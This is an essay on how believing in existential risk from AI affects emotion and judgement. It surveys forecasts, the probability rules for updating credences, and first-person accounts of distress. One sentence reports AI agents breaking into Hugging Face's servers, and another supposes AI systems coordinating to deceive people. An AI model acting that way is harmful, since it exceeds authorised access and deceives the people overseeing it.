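# Seeing existential risk clearly: its effects on emotion and judgement, and whether acceptance needs hope

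## Existential risk, short timelines and the emotions in question

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction is the simple case. The rest of the definition covers futures in which people survive but lose control of what happens to them for good, for instance under a tyranny that nobody can ever remove. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates. Artificial intelligence (AI) has moved from the margins of the subject to near its centre, partly because some of the people who build AI systems think those systems could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recently put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, in a post quoted by Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*. ("P(doom)" is slang for a figure like his.)

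Whether Hubinger is right is a separate question from how believing something like that affects a person. The effect depends partly on exactly what she believes.

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Calibration is the match between her credences and how often such claims prove true. For example, about one in five of the things that a well-calibrated person calls 20% likely will happen. Seeing a danger more clearly then means, fairly exactly, that one's credences about it have become better calibrated. The clearer view may be more or less alarming than the old one.

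"Short timelines" usually means the belief that AI able to transform or end human life will probably arrive within a few years. The belief is only about timing, so someone who holds it can still expect things to go well, and someone who doesn't can still expect a catastrophe a century from now.

### What informed people forecast in 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups about artificial general intelligence (AGI): its standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. It used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring a system on the market that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.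 According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039. Superforecasters expect it slightly earlier, in 2047.

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives very different dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive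 before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress much. The biggest influence on the forecasts was a new estimate from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate and that AI itself accounts for most of the speed-up. The group published in a hurry and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

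The two groups are mostly talking about the same thing. Outdoing top experts at virtually everything is, if anything, harder than meeting the institute's bar, yet the AI Futures Project expects it decades sooner. Some of the gap comes from how the institute framed its question, since its date has to leave time for a product to reach the market and for most of a panel to agree about it. The panel also answered six months before METR's estimate came out. But these differences seem too small to explain a gap of twenty-odd years.

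In other surveys, the wording does affect the answer. AI Impacts, a project that has polled published AI researchers since 2016, asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. For the similar-sounding question of when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, says the survey team cannot fully explain the difference. In a small poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). That poll's definition required only a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

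Estimates of catastrophe vary just as widely. AI Impacts asks researchers for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, and about a quarter of the researchers answered 25% or more. Only a tenth of those invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. Such averages also hide how much researchers disagree. In the survey that *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses for comparison, researchers shown the same wording gave answers from 0% to 100%.

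The Forecasting Research Institute's experts look much calmer, though they were forecasting a different outcome. In May and June 2026 they gave a 2% chance by 2050, and 5% by 2100, of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports those figures alongside higher ones (6% and 12.3%) from a set of leading AI models that the institute asked a similar question. A tenth of humanity is some 800 million people, but a disaster on that scale need not be existential, since the survivors might recover. A permanent loss of control that killed no one would count for AI Impacts but not for the institute.

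Estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower still. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks a better than 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years, defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

### How much of this anyone knows

Some of the relevant facts are well established. In May 2026 METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with an 80% success rate. AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is also an important fact that well-informed people disagree this much. The arrival dates and the probabilities of catastrophe are estimates, and so is part of the evidence behind them. For example, METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's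 true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Another weakness of the catastrophe estimates is that nobody can score them. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, tests forecasters by having them predict something measurable by a set deadline, then waiting for the result. Harford points out that waiting is not much use when the prediction is that all humans will die. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize winner who did much to found modern AI, has called 10% "not unreasonable", but said in the same interview that nobody really knows how to produce a sensible estimate. People could still check forecasts of AGI after it arrived, but experts have no track record in making them, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which makes their calibration difficult to judge.

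Narayanan and Kapoor make this point much more forcefully in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in 2026. Forecasters can derive a probability from past cases, as car insurers do from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing like losing control of a superintelligent machine has ever happened. Forecasters can also derive one from a theory, as they do for asteroids, which are purely physical systems, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people may mistake a guess for a measurement when it is given as a number.

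Narayanan and Kapoor direct this argument at governments, which owe the public reasons for what they impose. They don't object to private decision makers using forecasts they find useful. Someone working out how to live with the risk is a private decision maker. She still has to treat the danger as large or small when she decides what to do with the next ten years, and the lack of a good method is as much a reason to doubt a confident 0.1% as a confident 60%. But the argument does give her reason to hold her own estimate less firmly. If it drifts from 12% to 15% over a bad month, she has probably learned very little about the world.

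In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg said 60% to 80%, while others thought the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. Another group declined to give a figure, saying that too little is known to estimate one.

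### A clearer view and a gloomier one

People who have given up a comfortable belief can easily start to treat discomfort as a sign of accuracy, so that the grimmer of two views seems more honest. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are a good test of that habit because they moved in both directions during 2026. In February the group checked *AI 2027* against events, found that progress was running at about two-thirds of the pace it had expected, and moved its date for AGI later, to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Better information had made the picture less alarming. But in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median forecast for AI that makes human programmers dispensable from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported that its timelines had become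 only slightly shorter.

The bigger shock came in November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that the acceleration METR's estimate now implied had a probability of under 4% in even their most aggressive model from less than three months before. Someone who followed and trusted the group all year would have been right to relax a little in February and worry more in November.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of events, including his own, which had been too slow. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Better calibration on this narrow question would have given most people a more alarming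 view. These results are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because someone can correctly predict how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it kills anyone.

Short timelines and existential risk are still connected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A panellist with these estimates who went from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress would have reason to raise her overall estimate about fivefold, but she would still think there was a 90% chance of no such catastrophe this century.

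### One credence, several states of mind

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2050. Her estimate is close to the mean in the AI Impacts survey and well above that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. It stays the same throughout what follows.

Fear is an emotional response to a definite danger. Someone who reads about the break-in at Hugging Face and feels her stomach drop is afraid. Anxiety is apprehension about an uncertain future threat, and it is often persistent and hard to stop. If the same person is awake at three in the morning a week later, rereading forecasts although nothing in particular has happened, she is anxious.

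Ruth might instead stop paying into her pension and turn down a course she would have loved, because she can no longer see the point of working towards anything. This is despair, the loss of any sense that a desired outcome is worth pursuing. She thinks survival is four times as likely as catastrophe, so something other than her estimate of the risk is causing her despair.

Acceptance is harder to recognise from outside. It means believing an unwelcome fact and being able to think about it without struggling against it. Ruth may accept the risk and still be sad, and still spend every working day trying to reduce it. When a decision depends on the 20%, such as whether to have a child, she can take it into account and then stop thinking about it. A neighbour who has stopped thinking about the subject altogether might sleep equally well. The difference would show only when someone asked him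 for his estimate, or when he had to act on it.

On the standard account, to hope for an outcome is to want it and think it possible but not certain. Ruth therefore hopes in every one of these scenes, including the one about the pension, as long as she still wants humanity to survive. Some philosophers find that result odd and have looked for a richer theory. Optimism is a high credence that things will go well, so Ruth can become calmer or more hopeful while her estimate stays at 20%, but she cannot become more optimistic unless it changes. Whether she already counts as an optimist depends partly on the comparison. She is one compared with the Chalmers professors, but nobody would use the word for a passenger who boarded a plane with the same odds.

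These states also mix. Ruth can be frightened and hopeful in the same hour, and on some days the 20% may not feel real to her.

So her credence alone does not tell us how she is doing, and it leaves three questions open. The first is how a belief like hers affects people's mood, what they want, and how they judge the next piece of evidence. The second is whether anyone can hold it calmly without lowering the estimate, since a person who feels better may have accepted the figure or may have quietly stopped believing it. The third is whether working against the danger takes hope, or only the belief that some useful action is available. This question matters most for someone far gloomier than Ruth. If people who put the risk at 90% cannot work without hope, and cannot find hope at those odds, they have a standing motive to misjudge the risk.

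## Knowing a probability and feeling that it is real

Ruth's estimate can stay at 20% even on days when she cannot quite believe that anything will happen. A person's gut-level belief, the sense that something is real, can be weaker or stronger than their stated probability would suggest. For most of a decade, AI risk felt less real to Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about it, than his own estimate suggested. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he tries to work out how he should have interpreted this mismatch.

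He first heard about the risk from AI in 2013, at something like a picnic, and laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. After more reading he found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but the risk still felt abstract. He could picture burning cities when he thought about nuclear war and body bags when he thought about pandemics, but he had no picture for AI. Late one night, at a research institute in Oxford, he asked a man passing through the kitchen how to imagine it, and the man suggested "whirling knives".

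For a long time Carlsmith counted his lack of feeling against the argument. People sometimes sense things that their explicit reasoning misses, so if he claimed to believe in a danger but felt nothing, perhaps he should believe in it less.

### Surprised by what he had predicted

Carlsmith changed his mind about the danger from AI after trying the language models of early 2023, which made it feel more real to him. He had expected AI to improve quickly and had no theory on which progress was about to stall. If someone had asked him beforehand, he would have predicted roughly what he saw, but it still startled him.

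Carlsmith also describes seeing a picture of a small simulated town where researchers had put 25 AI characters, who organised a Valentine's Day party. He had already spent some time on the question of whether we live in a simulation, and when he saw the picture, the idea suddenly felt more likely. But he had learned almost nothing from it, because a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he had agreed.

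This is the core of Carlsmith's case for giving his gut scepticism less weight. If a feeling changes sharply when something fully expected happens, it was probably not responding to the evidence. Carlsmith seems to have been calm because he had not pictured things he already predicted. He had used Siri, for instance, but had never imagined a clever version of it. He compares himself to recruits leaving for a war, who may sincerely say they expect to watch friends die, yet not believe it in the relevant sense until they reach the trenches. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, made a similar point to him, that the Second World War was also abstract in 1935.

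The argument gives Carlsmith a good reason to stop treating his calm as a sign of safety, but much less reason to treat his later alarm as a sign of danger, because he had expected the models that alarmed him. A fluent chatbot is also better evidence about the speed of AI progress than about the chance of catastrophe.

### Today's credence and tomorrow's

Carlsmith's worry about his own reactions rests on a rule of probability. Let H be the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and let E be some piece of evidence that Ruth may or may not get tomorrow. Either E turns up or it doesn't, so her credence in H splits into two parts:

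P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

If Ruth responds properly to what she learns, her credence in H tomorrow will be P(H | E) if she learns that E is true and P(H | not-E) if she learns that it is false. The right-hand side multiplies each of these credences by her chance of having it and adds the results. This sum is the expected value of tomorrow's credence, and it has to equal today's credence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, gives this derivation in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

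*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives a small example. An analyst's best guess is that a process succeeds 50% of the time, and she is about to watch two trials. On her starting assumptions, there is a 30% chance of two successes, which would raise her estimate to 67%; a 40% chance of one, which would leave it at 50%; and a 30% chance of none, which would lower it to 33%. The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 50%, so merely thinking about the trials gives her no reason to change her estimate.

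Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% but thinks there is a one-in-two chance that she will later put it at 50%. Even if she drops to zero in the other half of cases, her expected later credence is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 0% = 25%, and it is higher if she ends up anywhere above zero. Her forecast therefore implies a credence of at least 25% now, which is incoherent with her 10%. She can raise the 10%, or she can lower her estimate of the chance that she will reach 50%. If she keeps the 10%, that chance can be at most one in five.

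The chance that a credence will ever double can be at most one half, and the chance that it will ever grow tenfold at most one tenth. This severely limits people with very low estimates. David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the risk, once put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. (He now thinks that too generous, and doubts that such estimates make much sense.) Anyone who holds that number can give at most a one-in-10,000 chance to ever reaching 0.2%. Yet they could easily also expect, if asked, that a few more years of impressive AI might make them a bit nervous. People who are nearly certain of catastrophe face the same limit. At 99.99%, a person can give at most a 1% chance to ever falling as low as 99%.

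Carlsmith applied the test to himself. In a 2021 report he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if such AI arrives. But when he pictured machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than 8% would warrant. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate. New evidence may explain some of the increase, though he suspects that the first number was simply wrong. If so, he thinks it is more sensible to admit the mistake and correct the estimate at once than to raise it slowly for the sake of consistency.

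The same arithmetic applies to moods. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument strikes him as suspiciously specific. Suppose Ruth's figure swings between 20% and 30%. Her chance of rising from 20% to 30% is at most two in three, and her chance of then falling back to 20% is at most seven in eight. The chance of ten such round trips is under half a percent. If she expects to make ten of them by the summer, she is probably not learning something about AI each time. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so the figure they give depends on which part they are thinking of.

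### When a predictable change is no mistake

The rule still allows someone to predict which way her credence will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that she is about to become more confident. She has a 99% chance of gaining one percentage point and a 1% chance of losing ninety-nine.

Grace gave Carlsmith a case closer to AI. A passenger on a boat going down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill her. She therefore puts her chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so after the first mile. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%. So she can predict, without making any error, that she will become more worried about something she thinks probably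 won't happen.

Many people who are fairly relaxed about AI are in a position like the passenger's. They may think that very powerful AI will probably arrive within a few decades, that it will probably turn out fine, and that good evidence about whether it will turn out fine will come late. If so, they should expect to grow modestly more worried as the AI arrives on schedule. The passenger's estimate rises by two points, from 10% to 12%. If she jumps to 50% on seeing no sign, either she has learned something else or her original 10% was wrong.

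Predictable changes of feeling are even easier to excuse, because the rule covers only credences. Ruth may know that a demonstration next month will frighten her, and it may do so without changing her estimate of 20%. Afterwards she may better understand what the 20% is a chance of, much as a soldier may understand what a casualty is better than a journalist who has the correct count. She makes a mistake if she bases her estimate on how frightened she is. Her estimate will then be low while the danger is far off and high when it is close, and she could have predicted that change.

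Carlsmith describes how she might lose money this way. (He ignores the difficulty of collecting on a bet about the end of the world.) Suppose she now thinks that catastrophe would be 20% likely if the next model turned out to be frighteningly clever. A ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe comes would then be worth $20 to her, so she agrees to sell one for $30 if the model is that clever. The model turns out to be frighteningly clever, her estimate rises to 50%, and she has to sell for $30 a ticket that she now values at $50.

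### Whether to trust one's later self

All this assumes that Ruth's later credence deserves her trust. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended Reflection, the principle that people should treat their future selves as experts. Under this principle, if Ruth were sure that she would believe something to degree 0.5 next year, she should believe it to degree 0.5 now. Critics replied with cases like that of Ulysses, who knew in advance that he would stop thinking straight when he heard the sirens. Van Fraassen (1995) answered them with a more general account of opinion.

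Briggs (2009), *Distorted Reflection*, gives six kinds of counterexample to Reflection. One involves a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take the drug tonight has no reason to believe this afternoon that she can fly. Briggs argues that Reflection holds only for people who are certain that they will respond properly to true evidence, and that everybody else should correct for the error they expect. Suppose Ruth learns that her later credence will be r, and she expects r to be D higher than her evidence will support. Her credence now should be r − D.

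For example, suppose Ruth's friend Persi is a magician eloquent enough to make her certain how a coin has landed. She thinks it 90% likely that he knows the result and 10% likely that he is guessing. If she finds out that he will convince her of heads, her credence in heads should now be 95%, which is the 90% plus half of the remaining 10%. D is five percentage points, the difference between that credence and the certainty he will produce in her.

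Carlsmith accepts that some later selves deserve no deference. People with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash now just because they know they will raise it on the plane. But he tends to trust his later self about AI, because that self will have seen far more. He also insists that if he meets the machine and feels calmer, his present self should take that seriously too. Being close to something can dull a reaction as well as sharpen it. An AI that passes a two-hour coding interview in four minutes can seem unremarkable to someone whose daily life is otherwise the same. A person with no idea which way her later self will err should put D near zero, and Reflection then holds for her after all. The disagreement between Carlsmith and someone who distrusts alarm therefore depends largely on whether D is positive, meaning whether being close to powerful AI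 makes people more frightened than the evidence warrants. Research on how fear affects risk estimates bears on that question, but Carlsmith's own experience cannot settle it.

A persuasive public lecture raises the same problem as Persi, and there is some data on one such lecture. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, before taking audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after. The main question was taken from AI Impacts and asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, with the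 added assumption that companies go ahead largely unimpeded. Attendees picked one of seven probability ranges.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't move at all. Of the 35 who did, 29 went up. Those who knew least beforehand moved most:

| Prior familiarity | Attendees | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean shift (percentage points) |
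|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One other attendee had never heard of the subject.) The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the gap between newcomers and experts developed during the evening. The drop among experts comes from only two people, too few to mean much.

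The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and the comparison leaves out half of the audience. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the poll was anonymous. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had a clear stake in the result. Above all, nobody measured accuracy, so the survey cannot show whether the attendees' estimates improved. Confidence also rose, most of all among newcomers, and it tended to rise in people whose estimates rose. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of genuine updating. But confidence can rise without good evidence, as it would among Persi's listeners on the nights when he was guessing.

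A shared upward shift doesn't prove that the audience reasoned badly. They all heard the same arguments, and if those were better than they had expected, all their estimates should have risen. But someone new to the subject who has read these results before attending a similar talk can predict that she will probably come out with a higher estimate. She should either raise her estimate beforehand or plan to discount some of the increase afterwards.

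### Bringing feeling and belief into line

Carlsmith recommends that people whose feelings lag behind their forecasts ask what they would think if the forecast came true, and give the answer weight now. The opposite remedy is to treat the lack of feeling as a clue that the forecast is wrong. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk* leans towards this remedy. He thinks protecting humanity from existential risk should be one of the top priorities of our time, but when people tell him they accept the arguments and are somehow unmoved, he encourages them to name what bothers them, talk about it and then see what they think.

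The two remedies are more compatible than they look. Putting a doubt into words may reveal a specific objection, for example that the argument requires many AI systems to coordinate in deceiving people, which seems unlikely. That objection deserves an answer. Or the doubt may rest only on the fact that the street outside looks normal, which it would whether or not the risk is real.

Nathan Barnard had taken the first route some months before Carlsmith's essay came out. He was a student who ran his university's group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* he describes coming to feel, and not just think, that he would one day die and that his beliefs about AI were true. He became depressed, put off exams and largely lost his motivation to work. He also became more concerned with his own survival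 and less with helping others. But he examined his beliefs about AI much more closely, and he thinks his views on AI safety are somewhat better as a result, though the gain was small and did not make up for the harm.

Barnard cautions that his case may not generalise. He has a history of ruminative obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a person gets stuck on unwelcome thoughts, and he had other troubles at the time. He had also always been good at acting on beliefs he held only intellectually, so he had little to gain from feeling them. It's hard to know how much of the damage to blame on AI, since he came to feel his own mortality in the same period.

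Carlsmith replied that how to handle one's feelings in practice is a separate question from what they are worth as evidence, and that people should attend to both. His essay had already warned that making the danger vivid isn't always productive. Barnard's account suggests that the two questions are hard to keep apart. He wrote in a later comment that, all things considered, feeling his beliefs had made him worse at forming true ones. An attempt to improve someone's judgement by making a danger vivid fails if the vividness leaves her depressed and muddled.

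Barnard also worries that some effective altruists look down on people who keep their distance from their emotions. Michelle Hutchinson defends that distance in *Feelings about the end of the world* (2026). She thinks there is a real chance that humanity will be wiped out within a decade or two, and she can't bear the thought that her son might not grow up. She keeps trying to understand, in concrete terms, how the future might go, but she limits how long she spends with the feelings because she fears they would do lasting harm to her ability to work and enjoy things. She compares this to learning how bright the sun is from instruments, without staring at it. She thinks she has a duty to help improve the world, but not to feel its sadness.

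Hutchinson's examples also give some reason to doubt that the strength of a feeling is a good guide to the size of a risk. Hutchinson was hit hard when a friend's spouse got a diagnosis with a 1% chance of death, although she isn't confident that humanity's chance of dying is as low as 1%. Another friend felt that the danger from AI was real only after talking to someone in a similar family situation who had reacted strongly. Such a conversation may change someone's life, but it gives hardly any information about how likely the catastrophe is.

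Still, the comparison with the sun depends on having an instrument. For existential risk from AI, the only instrument is people's own judgement, and Carlsmith's 5% is an example of how judging coolly and from a distance can go wrong. He caught the mistake partly through a thought experiment about how he would feel, which didn't require a year of dread. Ruth could do the same in an afternoon. She could split her 20% into the chance that very powerful AI arrives and the chance of disaster if it does, then picture the AI arriving and ask whether the second number still seems right. She might have to be frightened for part of the afternoon, but she wouldn't have to stay that way. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast on how much fear is appropriate to a real risk of extinction, describes fear as an alarm meant for short bursts of action.

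## How the belief can disrupt motives and values

A fright may be over by the evening, but coming to believe in an existential risk can also change what a person thinks is worth doing, and that can take much longer to settle. Anna Salamon (2020), in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, describes the change in detail. Salamon helped found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, partly so that more people will be able to think well about AI. Over twelve years she had talked with what she calls "small hundreds" of people who were partway towards taking seriously the idea that AI might transform or end human life. Her guess is that this often disrupts people more than losing a childhood religion does. She has seen it upset:

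- their belief that they may rest, sleep enough and spend money on themselves. Someone who used to buy hot cocoa without a thought now wonders whether buying it means that she doesn't care.
- their ability to enjoy company. They go to the beach with friends because the to-do list says that good altruists avoid burnout, and then can't remember how to hang out.
- their confidence in ordinary morality, and in other people's commitment to it. With so much at stake, perhaps getting results matters more than honesty.
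- their hobbies and their curiosity. They drop mathematics for its own sake, or history for fun, in favour of whatever they have heard is relevant to AI risk.
- their attachment to ordinary institutions, such as a day job, a PhD programme or a dance club.
- their sense of what is worth caring about. If happiness is what counts, they reason, they ought to want a universe filled with copies of one blissful mouse, and they wonder why that doesn't appeal.
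- their judgement about when to defer. Because the subject is so important, they may assume that more or less anyone at a well-known organisation knows better than they do what career they should have.

Fear hardly comes into this list. Most of these people seem to have become unsure what they are allowed to want.

### How people lose their footing

Salamon thinks part of the trouble lies in how people acquired their values. Believers and atheists mostly agree that it is worth getting out of bed and fine to care about one's friends. But someone who learned as a child that God is the reason for these things may doubt them for a while when she stops believing in God. She then has to work out which of her old convictions still hold, and some won't. Similarly, people usually learn why honesty is good while expecting the world to go on much as before. Salamon thinks many of the reasons for honesty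 are even stronger when the stakes are high, but someone whose picture of the future has just changed has to work this out again. Some of the disorientation may also be shock at the thought of one's own death and the death of everything one belongs to.

Salamon spends longest on a less obvious cause, to which CFAR contributed. People protect themselves from nonsense with rough habits, which she calls an "epistemic immune system". They say "I don't know" when they lack respectable evidence, and they avoid ideas and groups that feel wrong. They pursue many goals at once and are wary of serving only one. They also do many things simply because of their role, such as revising for an exam because they are students.

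Any of these habits can stop someone from thinking about AI risk, so a teacher who wants to help has a reason to weaken them. One CFAR class taught people to stop saying "because it's my job" and to name the result they wanted instead. Someone who has learned this well can judge a strange argument on its merits, but she has also lost some of what would have held her back from giving up her friends when such an argument seemed to require it.

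The teacher may not notice the damage. When Salamon worked as a maths tutor, she found after some months that she had been unconsciously training her pupils to act as if they understood her. This made the lessons feel successful and kept her from seeing what the pupils had failed to learn. Similarly, someone who gets better at overcoming people's resistance to an idea can miss the purpose that resistance served.

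Salamon doubts that keeping the subject abstract is enough to protect people, because many who told her that AI risk was only abstract to them burst into tears when she asked certain questions. She also thinks researchers do better work when they can picture the problem concretely, as Hutchinson tries to. In Salamon's experience, talking to someone who has been through the same thing can help a good deal.

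Her evidence comes from many conversations, which are enough to show that these things happen but not how often. Someone in her job mostly meets people who have sought out the subject, and hears less from those who took the danger seriously and carried on as before. Many of the people she describes had also adopted a demanding moral theory alongside their belief about AI, and some had been to her workshops.

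Salamon tried to separate some of these influences in the comments on her post. Early in CFAR's history, a participant had a manic episode a couple of weeks after a workshop, which the workshop may have helped trigger. She asked around and learned that meditation retreats, philosophy courses and going away to college occasionally do the same. She guesses that CFAR's workshops are good for people who arrive from a stable life and go back to it. She is less sure about people in the San Francisco Bay Area who have no job, family or other anchor and are searching for meaning. But she lists AI risk as a separate difficulty that is hard even on people with no connection to her community.

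### Guilt, conversion and lost trust

Several readers who replied to Salamon recognised themselves in her list but explained the disruptions differently. Kaj Sotala had gone through most of them and thought they had little to do with AI. More than once, a suicidal friend had clung to him for help, and he had caught himself thinking the same things, such as that he had no right to rest when somebody else was so much worse off. He concluded that part of him had believed all along that he was worthless, and that arguments about saving the world gave him new reasons to believe it.

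A morality that requires people always to do the most good appeals to someone in that state because it seems to offer redemption, but he can never feel that he has done enough to satisfy it. Sotala recovered partly by rejecting the more extreme versions of this morality, and more fully only after he dealt with the underlying feelings. He suspects that people with such feelings are especially drawn to movements that promise to save the world. If he is right, Salamon will have met an unusual number of them.

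The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that coming to believe in AI risk was more like finding a religion than losing one. Agonising over whether she may buy hot cocoa would be rather odd for a person who had stopped believing in God, but it makes more sense if she has just started. She has discovered something overwhelmingly important, she thinks she can affect it, and everything else now looks like something she could sacrifice. Mowshowitz added that belief in AI risk isn't a religion; he was comparing only what the two discoveries do to people's priorities.

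Ben Pace, who works on the forum where the post appeared, replied that part of the experience does feel like losing a faith. People tend to assume that civilisation is competent and that somebody sensible is dealing with the largest dangers. When they stop assuming this, he wrote, the power that "made things okay" is gone from the world.

Pace was badly disoriented at university. For about six months, whenever he met someone, he began by listing ten or fifteen possible topics and trying to rank them by usefulness, which put a lot of people off. When he turned 20, he gave ten friends a half-hour slide presentation on his plan for his life. A week later he noticed that it explained how to judge a plan but not how to come up with one. He calls these difficulties "transitional". They eased as he came to trust his own judgement and realised that he could get work through people who trusted him,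 without needing good grades. He thinks the whole process has made his life much better.

These explanations lead to different expectations. The table gives them, including some that the writers did not spell out:

| Explanation | Who should be hit hardest | Whether it should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Old reasons and protective habits give way (Salamon) | Potentially anyone who takes the idea in, but especially people without a job, family or other anchor | Largely, once they have found new reasons for what they still value |
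| Earlier guilt and a sense of worthlessness (Sotala) | People who react the same way to other demands on them | Only when they deal with the guilt |
| Something like a conversion (Mowshowitz) | People who think that they personally can affect the outcome | When they find room for ordinary life beside the cause, or stop thinking they have much influence |
| Lost trust in civilisation (Pace) | People who had relied on institutions to keep them safe | As they learn to rely on themselves, though the old feeling of safety may not return |

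Sotala provides the best single piece of evidence, because his reaction to his friends shows the same pattern without involving AI. But this is evidence about one person, and different explanations could be right for different people. Pace was also about 20 and worried about his degree, which can disorient a student regardless of AI.

Both men had recovered by the time they wrote. People who never recovered are probably less likely to describe it in a friendly discussion, so the thread may make the problem look more temporary than it is. Rose Hadshar's account in the same thread includes a relapse. Her partner had argued her into effective altruism, and she ended up in a job she disliked until reading D. H. Lawrence's *Women in Love* persuaded her that life was too short to be miserable. Later she decided to take herself and her work more seriously. She knew this was risky and thought that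 knowing would protect her, but she made herself unhappy and exhausted again before pulling back.

### The people who come after us

All these explanations concern people's habits, guilt or place in life, but the prospect of human extinction might make many activities pointless even for someone secure and well-adjusted. Samuel Scheffler argues something close to this in *The Afterlife* (2012), two Berkeley lectures later published in the book *Death and the Afterlife*. Scheffler, who doesn't believe in the usual kind of afterlife, uses the word to mean only that other people will go on living after we die.

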